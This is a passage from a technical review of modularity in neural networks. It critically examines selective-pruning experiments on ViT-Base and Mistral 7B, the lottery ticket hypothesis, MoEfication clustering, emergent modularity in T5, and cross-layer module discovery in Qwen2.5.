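| C (almost inactive on both) | 0.008 |

If the lowest-scoring neurons are deleted first, C would be deleted before B. Deleting an idle neuron does little harm, so the accuracy results would barely change. But an idle neuron would score low for every class and end up in every class's set, making the classes appear to share more neurons than they do.

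### Overlap in a trained and an untrained model

Pochinkov and colleagues also compared the sets of neurons directly. An average set contains about 4,600 neurons, and two such sets drawn at random would share about 580, or 12.5% of each set. A pair of classes that shared a quarter of their neurons would overlap only twice as much as expected by chance.

They then repeated the comparison on a ViT with random weights. Because an untrained model has no accuracy to lose, they could compare only which neurons each class activated most. The pattern of overlaps between classes still partly resembled that of the trained model.

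Pochinkov and colleagues take this as weak support for Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a large network with random weights already contains a much smaller subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could reach about the same accuracy as the whole network if trained alone from the same starting values. For image classes, this would mean that some neurons happen to favour insects from the start and that training strengthens this preference rather than creates it, which matches the paper's description of an inherent structure that training refines.

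However, the hypothesis concerns a network's particular initial weights. The random ViT has its own random weights, not the ones from which the trained ViT developed, so no neuron in one corresponds to any neuron in the other. The comparison can show that fish and aquatic mammals share many neurons in both models, but not that the neurons that favour fish after training are the ones that favoured them before. Showing that would require selecting neurons for each class at the start of a training run, selecting them again at the end, and counting how many were the same. A test of the hypothesis itself would also require training the small subnetwork alone.

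A simpler explanation is that similar images activate the same neurons in any network, even an untrained one. A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let d be the difference between the average input for a class and the average input for the baseline images. If a neuron has random weights w, the difference between its responses to the class and to the baseline is roughly proportional to w · d. Across many such neurons, the response differences for two classes have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between the classes' d vectors. If these differences are normally distributed and we select the top 12.5% of neurons for each class, the fraction of selected neurons that the classes share depends only on that correlation.

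| Correlation between the two classes | Shared fraction |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1% |
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 59% |

So the overlaps could range from far below chance to nearly five times chance without any training. They would also be largest for classes with similar colours, shapes and backgrounds, and such classes are often related. The direction of the effect should carry over to ViT-Base, but the exact figures don't, because real networks have many layers and the actual score is a ratio.

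Experiments on older networks support this explanation. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an early image classifier, then showed it faces and 15 other kinds of image. They found face-selective neurons in its last convolutional layer, although the shuffled network had learned nothing about faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites earlier work in which random networks could support some image classification. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes units in untrained networks that prefer a particular number of objects. This preference can come from adding up the outputs of other units, some of which become more active as the number rises and some less.

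AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and this may give it useful structure that a random transformer lacks. Still, a preference for faces can evidently arise without learning, and explaining it doesn't require a winning ticket.

The right baseline for a pair of classes' overlap in the trained model is therefore their overlap in untrained models, and only the excess over that can come from learning. Pochinkov and colleagues used a single random initialisation, so their comparison can't show how much the baseline varies between sets of random weights. The pruning results are stronger evidence, because the model had to learn to classify images accurately. If deleting the insect neurons makes the model worse at recognising spiders, it was using some of those neurons for spiders, even if the two classes share them only because their images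 look alike.

### Faces and objects

The best-known evidence for separate groups of units in a vision model comes from convolutional networks and from neuroscience. The human brain has an area that responds much more to faces than to other things, and researchers have long asked why. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two, although no separation was built in. Other categories separated from objects to varying degrees, with food and cars, for example, separating less than faces did.

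Unlike a CIFAR-100 superclass, faces come with their own task. The dual-task network in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) had to distinguish 1,714 individual people as well as 423 object categories. Telling people apart depends on small differences between images with the same basic layout, while telling a chair from a dog does not. A network may therefore benefit from processing faces separately in a way that it wouldn't for fish.

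Csordás and colleagues found that networks separate tasks that have different inputs and outputs. Faces and objects differ in both, as do cars and other objects, but the cars separated less than the faces did. The kind of discrimination a task requires probably matters too.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar specialisation in a transformer. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles images, sound and text. They assigned its units to positions on a simulated sheet of brain tissue and trained it further, with an added objective that favours similar responses in neighbouring units. They then showed it the videos that neuroscientists use to locate specialised brain areas in people. They chose selective units using half of the runs and measured those units'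 responses on the other half, to avoid picking units that looked selective only by luck.

The part of the model that processes images contained groups of about 260 to 350 units that responded most strongly to faces, scenes, objects, body parts or written words. The face units' average responses to ten kinds of stimulus had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the human face area.

The preferences were reliable but small. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured them with d′, the difference between the average responses to the preferred category and to other categories, expressed in standard deviations. It was 0.36 for faces and 0.14 for objects. If the responses are normally distributed with equal spread, a face would produce a stronger response than a non-face only about 60% of the time, and an object would produce a stronger response than a non-object 54% of the time. Most of these units also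 respond to many other things. When the researchers searched beyond the image part of the model, they also found units with visual preferences in the language part.

The units are grouped on the sheet partly because the added objective directly rewards grouping. The objective probably doesn't explain the preferences themselves, because a version trained without it matched the human response profiles about equally well. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that suppressing a group selectively impaired the corresponding kind of perception, and that activating it biased the model's perception. Together, these results are better evidence for specialised units than activity alone. However, the units are places on the simulated sheet rather than MLP neurons, so we can't compare their number with the sets from ViT-Base.

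Few studies have examined individual neurons in ordinary vision transformers, and *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes these models' internal organisation as relatively unexplored. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) examined the MLP neurons of CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches images with captions, on a dataset of simple coloured shapes. For each neuron, it calculated the entropy of its activity across the features in the images, which is low when the neuron responds mainly to one feature. A subset had low entropy and consistently responded most to one feature. The rest showed no clear pattern, but they may respond to things that the dataset doesn't contain.

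*ReMem* (2025) selected neurons by their influence on a vision transformer's answer rather than their activity. It examined the ten most influential neurons in one of the last MLP layers and found that what they respond to is a strong predictor of the image's class. The paper suggests that single neurons or small groups there may act as experts, divided largely by class. Ten neurons in a layer of thousands are too few to show that the whole layer works this way, and the most influential neurons are also the most likely to look specialised.

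*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of sound, comes closer to the experiments on CIFAR-100. It identified class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model and set their activations to zero. On a music dataset sorted by genre, zeroing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than zeroing random neurons did.

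## Text subjects in Mistral 7B

Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the pruning experiment on a language model, Mistral 7B, using sources of text instead of image classes. Of their 19 sources, 15 are parts of the Pile, and the other four are a second code collection and texts on physics, chemistry and biology. For each source, they pruned MLP neurons until the model's next-word accuracy on that source fell by 20%. They then tested each pruned model on the other sources and on subjects from the MMLU exam.

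Two collections of medical papers could depend on the same neurons merely because both are written as journal articles. The exam's multiple-choice questions look quite different from articles, so if pruning on articles also lowers the exam score, the deleted neurons did more than predict the phrasing of articles.

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe what each part of the collection contains. These are the ones that matter most here:

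| Source | Contents |
|---|---|
| PubMed Abstracts | Titles and abstracts of biomedical papers |
| PubMed Central | Full biomedical papers |
| NIH ExPorter | Summaries of applications for US medical research grants |
| FreeLaw | US court opinions |
| PhilPapers | Philosophy papers |
| EuroParl | Proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages |
| Ubuntu IRC | Chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system |
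| HackerNews | Comment threads, mostly about computing and start-ups |

### How to read the results

The results form a large table with one column for each pruned source and one row for each test dataset. Each entry is the pruned model's score as a percentage of the original model's score on the same test, so 100 means no change. Here are six of the entries.

| Source pruned | Tested on | Score, % of original |
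|---|---|---|
| PubMed Abstracts | Professional medicine (MMLU) | 62 |
| PubMed Central | Professional medicine (MMLU) | 65 |
| Biology | College biology (MMLU) | 75 |
| FreeLaw | Professional law (MMLU) | 100 |
| PhilPapers | EuroParl | 44 |
| Code | Abstract algebra (MMLU) | 118 |

Because of the stopping rule, each source should score about 80 after the pruning aimed at it. A score below 80 elsewhere in the same column means the pruning hurt performance on another test more than on its target.

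Professional medicine is such a case, but the two scores measure different things. Much of a medical paper is words like "the" and "of", which the pruned model can probably still predict. A 20% fall in overall accuracy could therefore hide a much larger fall on the technical words that the exam depends on.

### Medicine and biology

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so random guessing gets about 25% right. In standard tests, Mistral 7B gets about 68% of the professional medicine questions right. If its original score was similar here, guessing would appear in the table as 25/68, or 37% of the original. The fall from 100 to 62 would then be 38 points out of a possible 63, so the model would have lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

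The same calculation gives a loss of about 55% for PubMed Central. The difference between the two medical sources is too small to interpret, because the exam has 272 questions on professional medicine and the gap between 62 and 65 comes to about six of them. The model usually gets two thirds of the college biology questions right, and pruning on biology removed about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

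The model's right answers fell from about 186 to about 115 in professional medicine, and from about 96 to 72 out of 144 in college biology. Noise is unlikely to explain losses this large, so some of the neurons that favour medical or biological text also help the model answer questions on those subjects.

It is less clear what those neurons contribute. Many professional medicine questions describe a patient's symptoms and test results in clinical language, so a model could fail them because it has lost medical knowledge or because it can no longer process the description. Asking for the same facts in everyday words would help distinguish the two. If the model could still identify which organ makes insulin but failed on a technical case of diabetes, pruning would have damaged its ability to process clinical language more than its medical knowledge.

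### The law result

The FreeLaw entry, if taken at face value, is the most surprising result for an exam subject. Pruning made the model worse at predicting court opinions but did not change its score on professional law. This could mean predicting legal prose and answering legal questions depend on different neurons.

More likely, nobody measured the effect on professional law. That row is 100 in each of the table's first 12 columns, which include GitHub, chemistry and the European Parliament as well as FreeLaw. The rows for college medicine and school history are the same. Mistral 7B usually answers about 44% of MMLU's more than 1,500 professional law questions correctly, or roughly 680. Even with scores rounded to whole percentages, a net change of four correct answers would turn 100 into 99 or 101. Twelve different prunings are unlikely to all change the total by less than that.

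Pruning on biology cut the college biology score by a quarter, yet the table shows no change in college medicine, which covers much of the same material. A default value of 100 for tests that were never run would explain all three rows. Until someone reruns the test, the FreeLaw entry can't count as evidence for or against separate legal neurons.

### Philosophy and the European Parliament

Pruning on PhilPapers lowered the EuroParl score to 44, while pruning on EuroParl itself lowered it only to about 80. This is odd because philosophy papers and parliamentary debates have little subject matter in common.

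Non-English text may be the link between PhilPapers and EuroParl. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) state in *Datasheet for the Pile* that the PhilPapers collection kept its non-English papers, and that much of EuroParl is the same text repeated in different languages. Gao and colleagues estimate that the Pile as a whole is about 97.4% English. If PhilPapers contains more non-English text than the baseline data, selective pruning will pick out neurons for other languages along with any neurons for philosophy.

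A hypothetical neuron that is active only on non-English text would have a score roughly equal to the share of such text in the target data divided by its share in the baseline data. If those shares are 15% and 2.6%, the score is almost 6, high enough to rank the neuron near the top even though it has nothing to do with philosophy.

Nobody has published the share of foreign text in PhilPapers, but token counts allow a rough estimate. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-2 tokeniser, which was built for English and so uses more tokens for the same amount of text in other languages. EuroParl averages 0.388 tokens per byte, PhilPapers 0.269, court opinions 0.262 and modern books 0.248. If English philosophy has about the same ratio as the books, and foreign philosophy about the same as EuroParl, about 15% of PhilPapers is not in English. If English philosophy is closer to the court opinions, the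 share is about 5%. Errors in extracting text from PDF files would also raise the token count, so the true share could be lower.

Even a small share could produce the result, because pruning in each run stops once accuracy on that run's dataset has fallen by 20%. The PhilPapers run measures accuracy mostly on English, so the model's French and German can deteriorate much further than in the EuroParl run before pruning stops.

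Foreign text plausibly makes up 5–15% of PhilPapers, which corresponds to about 8–22% of the tokens because foreign text takes more tokens than English. Suppose the model was equally accurate on both parts before pruning, and the foreign part then lost 56% of its accuracy, as EuroParl did. For the total loss to reach 20%, the English part would have to lose 17% if foreign text were 8% of the tokens, but only 10% if it were 22%. Both losses are possible, so PhilPapers could meet the stopping rule without being full of foreign text.

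The sample could also have been unrepresentative. PhilPapers documents average about 20,000 GPT-2 tokens. If the sample used whole papers and was as large as the one for coding, it would hold only five, and a single paper in German would make up a fifth of it.

Alternatively, pruning may have removed neurons for abstract argument, which philosophers and politicians both use. Those neurons would have to handle argument in every language, because English is only one of EuroParl's 21 languages, and even a complete loss of accuracy on the English part could not lower the whole collection to 44. Another possibility is that pruning removed a neuron that the whole model relies on, as may have happened in Llama 2, and that accuracy fell first in the model's weaker languages.

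Foreign text seems the likeliest cause, but nobody has tested it directly.

Two simple experiments would settle whether foreign text is the cause. One is to rerun the pruning on only the English papers in PhilPapers, and the other is to test the existing pruned model on EuroParl one language at a time. If foreign text is the cause, the pruned model should lose far less performance on English debates than on Swedish or Slovenian ones.

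### Abstract algebra

Pruning on code appears to raise the abstract algebra score to 118% of its original value. The numbers are too small to conclude that neurons for code interfere with algebra.

The entries in the abstract algebra row are about 3.6 points apart, as we'd expect if the unpruned model got 28 questions right, since each question would then be worth 1/28 of its score. A score of 118% would mean 33 right answers instead of 28, out of MMLU's 100 abstract algebra questions.

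Guessing every answer would get about 25 right, so Mistral 7B was barely above chance in abstract algebra before pruning. If two models each had a 28% chance of getting any question right, independently of each other, their totals would differ by five or more almost half the time. Large differences are less likely here because the pruned and unpruned models will give many of the same answers. But the row has 19 entries, and the highest of 19 noisy scores will usually look like an improvement.

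The row can't show much damage either. Guessing would score 25/28, or 89%, of the original, so even pruning that removed all of the model's ability to do algebra would appear to do little damage.

Pochinkov and colleagues report no significance tests, and the table has 361 entries for the text sources alone, so some will look odd by chance. The falls in medicine and biology are too large to dismiss this way, but a difference of a few points between two exam subjects could usually be due to chance.

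### Overlap between sources

The pruned sets contained 3.4 ± 2.6% of the model's MLP neurons, which is about 15,600 neurons on average and 3,700 to 27,500 within one standard deviation. The sets for image classes contained 12.5%, but pruning them had to reduce accuracy by at least 50%, so the smaller share for text doesn't show that text subjects are more concentrated.

Overlap was high among the medical sources. Duplicate documents don't explain the overlap between the two PubMed collections, because Gao and colleagues excluded papers from PubMed Abstracts if their full text was in PubMed Central. The medical sources also differ in form, with one made up of short abstracts, one of full papers and one of grant summaries. Their shared neurons therefore probably respond more to biomedical content or vocabulary than to document layout.

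Ubuntu IRC and HackerNews also shared many neurons. Both are about computing and consist of informal messages between people with usernames, so the overlap doesn't show whether the neurons respond to the subject or to the conversational format.

It is uncertain how far these overlaps exceed chance, because the text gives 3.4% as the average size of the pruned sets, but the caption of the overlap figure refers to the top 1% of neurons. A shared fraction of 10% would be about three times chance for sets of 3.4% and ten times chance for sets of 1%. Sets of a fixed size would make sense for a comparison with an untrained model, where accuracy can't determine when to stop pruning.

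Overall, the sets of neurons for different sources overlapped less in the trained model than in a randomly initialised copy, which is the right baseline here too. This suggests that training made those sets more distinct.

The overlap may be high in the untrained copy because its neurons haven't learned to respond to anything in particular, so each reacts weakly to a random mixture of words. Code, chat logs and mathematical papers all contain fewer ordinary English sentences than general text does, and neurons that happen to react to that difference could rank highly for all three. Training would then reduce the overlap by making each neuron respond to a narrower range of text. However, as in the vision experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues used only one untrained copy.

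### Subject, style and attention

The sources in the Pile differ in subject, vocabulary and style, so the experiment changes all three at once. The exam helps separate these for medicine and biology, but most sources have no exam that matches them as closely.

A better design would vary subject and style separately, by comparing medical papers with medical chat and computing papers with computing chat. Neurons that responded more to both kinds of medical text than to either kind of computing text would be sensitive to subject, and neurons that responded more to both kinds of chat than to either kind of paper would be sensitive to style.

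The table also lacks a comparison with random deletion, which Pochinkov included in his earlier experiments in *LLM Modularity*. Without it, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the number of neurons deleted, which varies even more between text sources than between image classes.

Pochinkov and colleagues also pruned only MLP neurons, although the coding experiments by Pochinkov and Schoots had shown that attention neurons can carry some of the difference between kinds of text. If Mistral 7B handles part of a subject in its attention blocks, the pruning leaves that part in place. Reaching the 20% target may then require deleting more MLP neurons, including some that other subjects need, which would make the subjects look more entangled than they are.

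A skill may also be spread over so many neurons that no choice of them isolates it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes attempts to preserve a model's performance on one narrow kind of data while pruning everything else. It reports distributed representations in networks trained on an artificial task, and uses a regularisation method, which adds a penalty during training, to help with both pruning and unlearning. Extra training of that kind might separate medicine from biology more cleanly in Mistral 7B, but it would change the model, so the result would no longer show how the original was organised.

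## Clustering neurons without naming a task

Each pruning experiment began with a label such as "code" or "insects", but the model's neurons may not be organized by those categories. An algorithm can instead group neurons by their weights or activity, and researchers then find out what each group does. However, clustering algorithms return clusters even from random data, so researchers also have to show that a model's clusters are better than those expected by chance.

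### Clusters in the connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for clusters in small image classifiers using only the weights. They treated each network as a graph. The neurons are points, and each weight is a link between two neurons in neighbouring layers, with a strength equal to the weight's absolute value. A good division into groups has strong links within groups and weak links between them. They scored a division into groups X₁, …, X_k by its normalised cut:

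n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total link strength of each neuron in the group, added together. Each term is therefore the fraction of a group's link strength that leads out of it. With 12 groups, the score is 0 if no links run between groups, and about 11 for random groups of equal size, because about eleven twelfths of each group's link strength leads out of it. Before training, networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

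Training usually lowered the score, but a few large weights could lower it regardless of how they were arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout were usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies, while penalising large weights tended to remove this advantage. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the group, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Its results were less consistent. Of ten networks trained on the CIFAR-10 images, five were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies.

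Filan and colleagues tested how clustering relates to what a network computes, using images of two handwritten digits side by side. In one version, the digits matched and the network had to name the digit. In the other, they were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process each half separately before combining them. The networks that added were more clusterable compared with their shuffled copies, but their n-cut was no lower than that of the networks that named digits.

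### MoEfication

This kind of graph groups a neuron with the neurons it sends signals to or receives signals from. MoEfication instead groups neurons in the same MLP layer that tend to be active together. Zhang and colleagues developed it to make models faster. Only a few per cent of the neurons in T5 are active on a typical input, so most of the computation in its MLP layers produces zeros. If the active neurons were in a few clusters, the model could compute those and skip the rest. The name refers to "mixture of experts" models, which have separate MLP blocks ("experts") and a router that selects which of them process each token.

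The conversion has three steps:

1. Divide each MLP layer into clusters of 32 neurons. T5-Large has 4,096 neurons per layer, which makes 128 clusters.
2. Train a small network, the router, to predict each cluster's total activation from the layer's input x.
3. For each input, compute only the clusters with the highest predictions and treat all other neurons as zero.

Zhang and colleagues formed the clusters in two ways. The first treats each neuron's input weights wᵢ as a point in space and applies balanced k-means. Ordinary k-means places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. The balanced version also keeps all the groups the same size, which suits parallel hardware. Neurons with similar weights should be active together because

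|wᵢ · x − wⱼ · x| ≤ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ‖x‖

If the distance between two neurons' weights is small, their weighted sums must be close on every input. But neurons with very different weights can also be active together. For example, one neuron might respond to brackets in Python code and another to indentation.

The second method uses the activations directly. It runs the model on training examples and computes a co-activation value for each pair of neurons:

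co-activation(n, m) = Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x) · 1[hₙ(x) > 0 and hₘ(x) > 0]

Here hₙ(x) is neuron n's weighted sum on input x, and the last factor is 1 when both neurons are active and 0 otherwise. If neuron n has activations 2, 0 and 3 on three inputs and neuron m has 1, 4 and 2, their co-activation is 2 + 0 + 6 = 8. These co-activations are the strengths of the links between neurons in a graph. A partitioning algorithm then divides the neurons into groups of equal size, keeping the total strength of the links between groups as low as it can.

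The converted T5 models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10–30% of their MLP parameters for each input. Larger models needed a smaller share. T5-XLarge, with 3 billion parameters, kept nearly 98% on two of the three main tests using 10% of its neurons, while T5-Small needed 30–40% to do as well.

Zhang and colleagues also examined which clusters T5-Small used in one of these tests, which involved judging the sentiment of film reviews. The router chose some clusters for more than 80% of inputs and others for less than 10%. The inputs that used a rarely chosen cluster resembled each other, which suggests these clusters are specialised. But all the inputs came from film reviews, so the pattern can't show whether any cluster specialises in a subject or a task.

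### How well random clusters do

Zhang and colleagues found that random clusters did nearly as well, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence that MLP layers consist of modules than it seems. These are T5-Large's accuracies in percent when it used 20% of its neurons and a trained router. SST-2 is the film review test, MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE tests reading comprehension.

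| Clusters | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| By co-activation | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| By similar weights | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Random | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |

Random clusters kept 92–98% of the original accuracy, so most of the result comes from sparsity alone. Suppose 100 of a layer's 4,096 neurons are active, about average for T5-Large, and are scattered at random over 128 clusters. Some clusters will have two or three active neurons and almost half will have none. The 26 clusters with the most active neurons, 20% of the total, will contain about 56 of the 100. The router also favours clusters with a large total activation, so it tends to select the most strongly activated neurons.

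A harder test replaces the router with one randomly picked neuron from each cluster. The model uses the clusters whose picked neurons have weights that most closely match the input, which works only if those neurons are typical of their clusters. On MNLI, where guessing gets about a third right, accuracy was 36.3% with random clusters, 36.4% with weight clusters and 68.5% with co-activation clusters. On RACE, where guessing gets a quarter right, the figures were 29.2%, 41.8% and 54.7%.

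Neurons in the co-activation clusters evidently act together. There is much less evidence for the weight clusters, the kind that Pochinkov and colleagues later used to study modularity. The co-activation clusters also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues built them from training examples for the task they tested.

### Gated layers

MoEfication was designed for ReLU, which produces exact zeros. BERT uses a smoother activation function, so Zhang and colleagues replaced that function with ReLU and trained the model for another 400 steps before converting it.

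In a gated layer, each neuron has two sets of input weights, uᵢ and gᵢ, and gᵢ controls the gate. In *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) cluster the gate weights gᵢ and apply the same grouping to the layer's other two matrices. They do this because a gate near zero silences the neuron whatever uᵢ · x is. Clustering by u would group two neurons with identical u but opposite g, even though they would almost never be strongly active together.

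When Szatkowski and colleagues applied the original MoEfication to Gemma-2B, a gated model, its performance collapsed, which they traced to the router. The training procedure divides each cluster's total activation by the largest in the batch, and models of this size have a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest. The router's target for nearly every cluster is therefore close to zero, so it learns little about them. Training the router to predict the size of each cluster's output largely solved the problem, so the collapse provides little evidence about whether Gemma's neurons form modules.

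Smaller clusters usually worked better, until the router itself required too much computation. If a layer consisted of modules of 32 neurons that always activated together, splitting them further would not reduce computation. The benefit of smaller clusters suggests that an active cluster still contains many idle neurons on a typical input.

### Do the neurons in a cluster share a function?

Neurons can be active together without doing the same job. Much of the MoEfication team returned to this question in a later paper. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, tested the neurons of T5 on 576 small yes-or-no problems of three kinds:

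- 529 require telling apart two meanings of a word.
- 39 require recognising whether statements of fact are true, with one problem for each type of fact.
- 8 come from standard language tests, such as judging sentiment.

For each problem, they measured how well each neuron's highest activation in a text separated the "yes" texts from the "no" texts. They treated the top 1% of neurons in each layer as that problem's neurons. They then used MoEfication to divide each layer into 16 clusters and counted how many of these neurons each cluster contained.

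If the neurons were scattered at random, the counts would follow a hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Zhang and colleagues added up each cluster's counts over all problems of one kind and called the cluster functional if random scattering would produce a total at least that high less than once in a thousand times. The table shows the share of clusters that passed.

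| Model and clusters | Word meanings | Facts | Language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random clusters | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random clusters | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, MoEfication clusters | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

Only about 0.1% of random clusters should pass the test, but in the trained model, a quarter passed for word meanings. The test assumes that the 529 problems are independent, but the same neurons in the trained model often rank highly for many of them. Any cluster containing such a neuron gets credit for all of those problems.

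The middle row is therefore the fair baseline. Compared with it, MoEfication adds little for word meanings but a lot for facts and language tests. Zhang and colleagues also tested each problem separately, which avoids the difficulty. About 3–4% of the MoEfication clusters passed, versus 0.1% of random ones.

Neurons with similar functions seem to gather in the same clusters, but only partly. For the language tests, a functional cluster held on average only about a fifth of the relevant neurons in its layer, which is 3.3 times the one-sixteenth that an even spread would put there.

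To test whether the model depends on these clusters, Zhang and colleagues also divided each layer into 96 clusters, ranked the clusters by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four language tests, and added random noise to the activations in the top-ranked ones. Disturbing 10% of the clusters in the last four layers lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6%, accuracy fell further than when they added noise to the same number of top-ranked individual neurons. They concluded that the neurons in a cluster work together.

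That is good evidence that performance on the language tests depends on these clusters, but not that the clusters are specific to any one test. Accuracy also fell on five tests that were not used in the ranking. The clusters may support a general ability to classify text, or the noise may have disrupted the model more widely. Adding noise to randomly chosen clusters would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper's random comparison used individual neurons. Testing whether the model could still distinguish word meanings would show whether the damage was specific to the language tests.

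Zhang and colleagues got a much weaker result with Switch Transformer, which is built with separate experts. They restricted the last four layers to certain experts, then trained the model briefly on each of seven language tests and measured its accuracy. It averaged 74.5% with only the functional experts, 72.8% with only the same number of other experts and 73.2% with no restriction. Once trained, the other experts evidently performed nearly as well as the functional ones.

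During T5's training, the ranking of clusters by how well they handled each problem had largely settled after 15% of the training steps, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. An average over many neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because random clusters settled more slowly than the MoEfication clusters. Training may therefore fix roughly what each group of similar neurons does before it fixes what each neuron does.

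### Do the pruned neurons fall into clusters?

Pochinkov and colleagues combined clustering with selective pruning. The pruning score identifies neurons specific to a category, such as insects or medical papers, while MoEfication clusters the neurons in each layer without using those labels. If both methods detect the same modules, the neurons selected for pruning should fall mostly in a few clusters.

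Each cluster lies within one layer, so the researchers selected the same share of neurons in every layer. In ViT-Base, the top 12.5% is 384 neurons per layer, and each layer has 96 clusters of 32 neurons. In Mistral 7B, the top 3.4% is about 487 neurons per layer, and each layer has 128 clusters of 112. In both models, the average cluster contains about four selected neurons.

To measure concentration, they counted the selected neurons in each cluster, sorted the clusters from most to fewest, and plotted the running total. Economists use a similar curve to measure income inequality. For example, there might be 12 selected neurons in four clusters.

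| Cluster, fullest first | Selected neurons | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% |

The curve starts at zero, and each cluster covers a quarter of the horizontal axis. The area under it is

0.25 × (0.375 + 0.833 + 0.958 + 1) = 0.79

where each number in brackets is the curve's average height over one cluster. If every cluster had three of the neurons, the curve would be a straight diagonal and the area would be 0.5. If all the neurons were in one cluster, the area would be 0.875 here and almost 1 with 96 clusters.

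The paper gives 0.5 as the value for a perfectly even spread, but that isn't what chance would produce. If 384 neurons fall at random into 96 clusters, a few clusters will get eight or nine and one or two will probably get none. Sorting the clusters turns this luck into a curve above the diagonal. The area equals

1/2 + D / (4m)

where m is the average number of selected neurons per cluster and D is the average difference between the counts of two clusters drawn at random. In the example, D is 3.5 and m is 3, which again gives 0.79. For random assignment, D is about 2.1 in both models, so the area is about 0.63 in ViT-Base and 0.64 in Mistral 7B. An area of 0.65 would therefore indicate almost no match.

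Pochinkov and colleagues compared the trained models with randomly initialised ones rather than treating 0.5 as chance. The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained models. In ViT-Base, the match was strongest in the early layers. In Mistral 7B, it was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle.

They suggest that similar weights predict the class best in layers close to the image or the text. A neuron in an early layer of ViT-Base probably responds to something simple, such as green texture, and neurons with similar weights will respond to it too. If green texture is common in pictures of insects, the whole cluster will favour insects. In the middle layers, neurons that favour medical papers may do so for many reasons and therefore have quite different weights.

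Taking the same share of neurons from every layer could also contribute to the pattern. If Mistral's middle layers contain few neurons that strongly favour a source, the top 3.4% will include many with only a weak preference, and those may be scattered. The clustering method could also have weakened the match in Mistral. Pochinkov and colleagues describe clustering the input weights of both models and don't mention Mistral's gate weights, which Szatkowski and colleagues consider the better guide to when a neuron is active.

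A large area doesn't show that different classes use different clusters. If the neurons for fish and those for furniture filled the same ten clusters, both areas would be large. To show separate modules, the researchers would also need to compare which clusters each class uses.

### Modules that span layers

A skill such as programming probably needs neurons in many layers, and MoEfication can't group neurons from different layers. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) clusters the neurons of all layers at once, along with the texts that activate them. It uses Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

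Their data is a large table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the text's tokens, rescaled so that every neuron has the same mean and spread. The aim is to divide the rows and columns into K modules, each a set of neurons Uₖ paired with a set of texts Sₖ, so that the neurons are especially active on their own texts. The objective to maximise is

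L = ξ × B

Here ξ is the average of all the entries that pair a neuron with a text from its own module. On its own, it would reward many tiny modules of extreme values beside one huge module. B prevents this by averaging the modules' sizes in a way that punishes small ones:

B = K / Σₖ (1 / (|Uₖ| |Sₖ|))

Splitting 100 neurons and 100 texts into two modules of 50 neurons and 50 texts each gives B = 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10 of each, B falls to about 198.

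There are too many possible divisions to try them all, so the algorithm starts from a rough clustering and alternates between two steps. It first keeps the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L. Then it keeps the neurons fixed and does the same for each text. It stops when a full round changes nothing. At that point no single move can improve the division, though a different starting point might lead to a better one.

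Yu and colleagues compared their method with five standard clustering algorithms. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, their method reached an L of 25.2 million, compared with 16.9 million for the best of the others. This is as expected, since only their algorithm was designed to maximise L. Their heatmap shows that each set of neurons is most active on its own texts, which mostly just confirms that the algorithm worked as intended.

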